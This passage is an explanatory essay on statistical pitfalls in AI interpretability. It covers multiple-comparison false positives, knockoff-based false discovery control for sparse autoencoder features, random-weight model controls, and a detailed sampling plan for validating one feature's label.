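In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found voxels that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a huge number of voxels without correcting for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights. Some components of the model's activity correlated with whether film reviews were positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A standard correction would probably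 remove these correlations.

Nasr and colleagues reported that 9.6% of 37,632 units in an image-recognition network responded to the number of objects in a picture. They used 336 pictures of dots and other shapes, with seven for each combination of 16 numbers and three styles. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with more pictures. The share fell to about 2% with 20 pictures per combination and to zero with 80. In an untrained network, 12.8% of units appeared to respond to number when tested with the original seven pictures per combination.

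Zhang and Wu blame the small number of pictures relative to units. But at a threshold of 0.01, only about 376 units would pass by chance, and Nasr and colleagues found 3,601. Their requirement about style probably matters more. A unit had to show a significant effect of number and no significant effect of style, alone or in combination with number. With few pictures, a real effect of style can easily go undetected, so a unit that responds to both can pass. More pictures would reveal the effect and exclude the unit. Similarly, a language model feature may respond to topic even if ten texts show no clear effect of it.

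A strict correction for 16,384 tests would require a *p*-value below about 0.0000006 to keep the chance of even one false positive under 1%. Researchers who can tolerate a few false positives often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of positive results that are false.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for SAE features with a method called knockoffs:

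1. For each feature, generate a synthetic copy that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features. Do this without looking at the labels to be predicted.
2. Train one classifier to predict the labels from the features and copies together.
3. For each feature $j$, subtract the size of the copy's weight from the size of the feature's own weight to get $W_j$.
4. Keep features whose $W_j$ is above a threshold.

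If a feature tells the classifier nothing new about the labels, it is interchangeable with its copy, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many false finds are above $t$. For a target rate $q$, the threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews to find features associated with positive or negative sentiment in an SAE for the small model Pythia-70M. With $q = 0.1$, the method kept 129 of 512 features, of which about 13 or fewer should be false on average.

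That guarantee holds only if the copies have the right statistical distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, which poorly matches features that are zero on most texts. The method also needed more texts than features, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features and may have left out rare but important ones.

The test doesn't show that the other 75% of the tested features are noise or spurious correlations, although Enkhbayar describes them that way. A real link may have been too weak to detect, or a feature may have duplicated information in another one. Knockoffs also protect only against chance correlations. If positive reviews contain more exclamation marks, a feature that responds to exclamation marks can pass the test, and someone could mislabel it "positive sentiment". Telling those two explanations apart requires different texts.

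### What a current test can miss

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) uses one of the more careful automatic tests, which includes both random inactive excerpts and hard negatives on which a similar feature is active.

For randomly chosen features in Pythia-6.9B, the average AUROC (0.5 is guessing) was 0.812 with random inactive excerpts and 0.700 with hard negatives. Testing only on random inactive excerpts would therefore probably let some explanations score well even though they describe only the general topic.

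The test would still fail to rule out several of the rival explanations to "urgent deadlines". All the excerpts come from Wikipedia articles, so they contain no emails, chat messages or informal writing. Each has at most 33 tokens, which is too short to show the effect of something several paragraphs earlier. The hard negatives might include texts about other kinds of time limit, taken from a similar feature, but they aren't designed to vary position or length. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the feature is in ordinary text.

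These gaps matter more to someone who wants to use a high-scoring explanation than for the study's purpose of comparing two ways of training SAEs. Both had the same kind of test, so an easy test may not have favoured either one.

### Random models as controls

A researcher can also run the whole procedure on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of the Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activity, and had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each SAE and score the explanations.

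The scores were often close to those for the trained models, particularly in the larger models. But they depended on the text having some consistent structure. When the researchers gave a trained model a new random embedding each time a token appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

Random models can produce high explanation scores because they still receive each token as its own vector. A feature can therefore respond to one word even if the model has learned nothing about that word, and "activates on the word 'return'" may be a correct explanation of that feature. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while features from random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim that average explanation scores don't show SAEs finding more in trained models,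 but not that SAEs find nothing more there.

Comparing against a model with random weights tests whether the trained model learned the concept, but not whether the explanation correctly describes which inputs activate the feature. If an abstract label such as "urgent deadlines" scores 0.8, it would help to know how often equally abstract labels score 0.8 on features from a random model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but restricted what the sparse autoencoder (SAE) could learn. One version froze the encoder's weights at their random starting values, another froze the decoder's, and a third let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones.

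The restricted SAEs still learned a lot, so that result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. When the decoder stayed fixed, the encoder could still learn when to activate each feature. In the third version, the cosine between a feature's direction and its initial direction had to be at least 0.8, so a direction of length 1 could still have a component of up to 0.6 perpendicular to the initial one. But the comparison does show that a high average score is little evidence that the SAE has found the directions the model uses.

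The choice of random model depends on the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests alternatives such as randomizing only one part of the network or using a partly trained version. It also helps to train a second SAE on the same model and check whether the feature reappears. In the study of massive activations, on average 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2's SAE had no close match in a second one. A researcher who thoroughly tested an explanation of such a feature might still learn mostly about one SAE rather than about GPT-2.

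### A sampling plan for one feature

A thorough test needs several kinds of input because each can expose different errors. The following plan is for the imaginary "urgent deadlines" feature, whose label came from web text. The numbers are a reasonable starting point, not a standard.

| Inputs | Number | What they test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random web text on which the feature is inactive | 300 | How often ordinary text fits the label without activating the feature |
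| Activating texts, 50 from each quarter of the activations | 200 | Whether the label also fits weak activations |
| Texts that fit the label, found without using activations | 300 | How often the feature misses urgent deadlines |
| Hard negatives | 200 | Single words, topic, format and the other rivals |
| Paraphrases of 50 activating texts, two each, plus 100 unrelated paraphrases | 200 | Whether the exact wording matters |
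| Deadlines from 1 to 30 days away, in 10 sentences | 300 | Whether activation depends on urgency |
| Optimized texts from 20 separate searches | 20 | Causes that nobody thought of |
| Held-out chat messages: 300 that fit the label and 200 that activate the feature | 500 | Whether the label holds for another source |

Each random excerpt should come from a different document, so that the samples are close to independent. At least 20 hard negatives should test each of the seven rival explanations, and the rest can come from texts that activate similar features.

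Paraphrases of a different text provide a baseline. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that rare features in one kind of SAE stayed active on 69% of true paraphrases, but were also active on 45% of the unrelated ones. A modified SAE raised these figures to 76% and 51%. The gap between them grew by only about one percentage point, so most of the apparent improvement came from features being active more often in general.

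The sweep could use the sentence "The report is due in *x* days." Activation should fall as *x* rises. As with the Tylenol doses, the sweep needs a control, such as "You have *x* days of holiday left", to check whether the feature just responds to small numbers.

An optimized text that strongly activates the feature but has nothing to do with deadlines is a counterexample to the label. The researcher can search the corpus to see how common similar texts are. If the search finds none, the label may still be good enough for web text.

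The researcher may revise the label until they look at the chat messages. After that, the label and the activation level that counts as "active" have to stay fixed. If the researcher changes the label after seeing the results, they have to test the new one on new messages. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also recommends using separate data for writing and testing explanations.

Suppose 276 of the 300 chat messages that fit the label activate the feature. Recall is then 92% (95% confidence interval about 89 to 95%). Suppose also that the label fits 150 of 200 messages drawn at random from all those that activate the feature. Precision is then 75% (95% confidence interval about 69 to 81%). Sampling from the activating messages preserves the base rate, so this estimate avoids the balanced test's problem. If many of the other 50 messages are about shops closing soon, "time running out" might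 be a better label.

The plan uses about 2,000 texts, and a person or model would have to judge roughly 1,300 of them. At the rate Oikarinen and colleagues paid for image ratings, rating each of these texts twice would cost about $11 per feature, or over $170,000 for an SAE with 16,384 features. Text takes longer to read than an image, so the cost would probably be higher. A test this thorough makes sense for a feature in a safety monitor but not for every feature in a dictionary.

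### Explanations from weights and outputs

All these inputs test when a feature activates, which some researchers think is the wrong thing to test. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that explanations based on activating texts are only correlational. Such an explanation can be accurate without describing what the feature changes in the model.

They start with the feature's weights instead. Write $w_{enc}$ and $w_{dec}$ for the directions that the feature reads from and writes to, $W_E$ for the model's token embeddings, and $W_U$ for the matrix that turns its final activity into a score for each possible next token. Leaving out a normalization step, they calculate

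$$\ell_E = w_{enc}W_E^T, \qquad \ell_U = w_{dec}W_U$$

High values in $\ell_E$ show which input tokens should activate the feature, and high values in $\ell_U$ show which next tokens it makes more likely. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the top predicted tokens include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Finding these tokens requires no input texts, so the result can't depend on a badly chosen corpus.

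Liu and Deng then checked whether the features affected the model as predicted. They switched off features with a clear group of output tokens and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, the change was larger than when they switched off a similar-sized feature without a clear group. But they ran each test on the text that activated the feature most, so the results don't show what weak activations do.

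The method also covers only some of an SAE's features. On average, about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models had a clear group of output tokens, and this figure depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose partly by inspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, clear groups of input tokens were common in early layers and rare after the first third of the model, while clear groups of output tokens became common only in later layers. A feature such as "urgent deadlines" might have neither kind of group.

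In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a less radical approach, adding information about a feature's outputs to the usual automatic descriptions so that a description could cover both what activates the feature and what it promotes. This makes sense because the two can differ. For example, Tan and colleagues' agents chose features that were selective but steered the model poorly.

Both approaches still require input tests. Liu and Deng point out that switching a feature off tests its effects, not what activates it. If the weights suggest that "deadline" activates a feature, someone still has to run texts with and without that word through the model to check.
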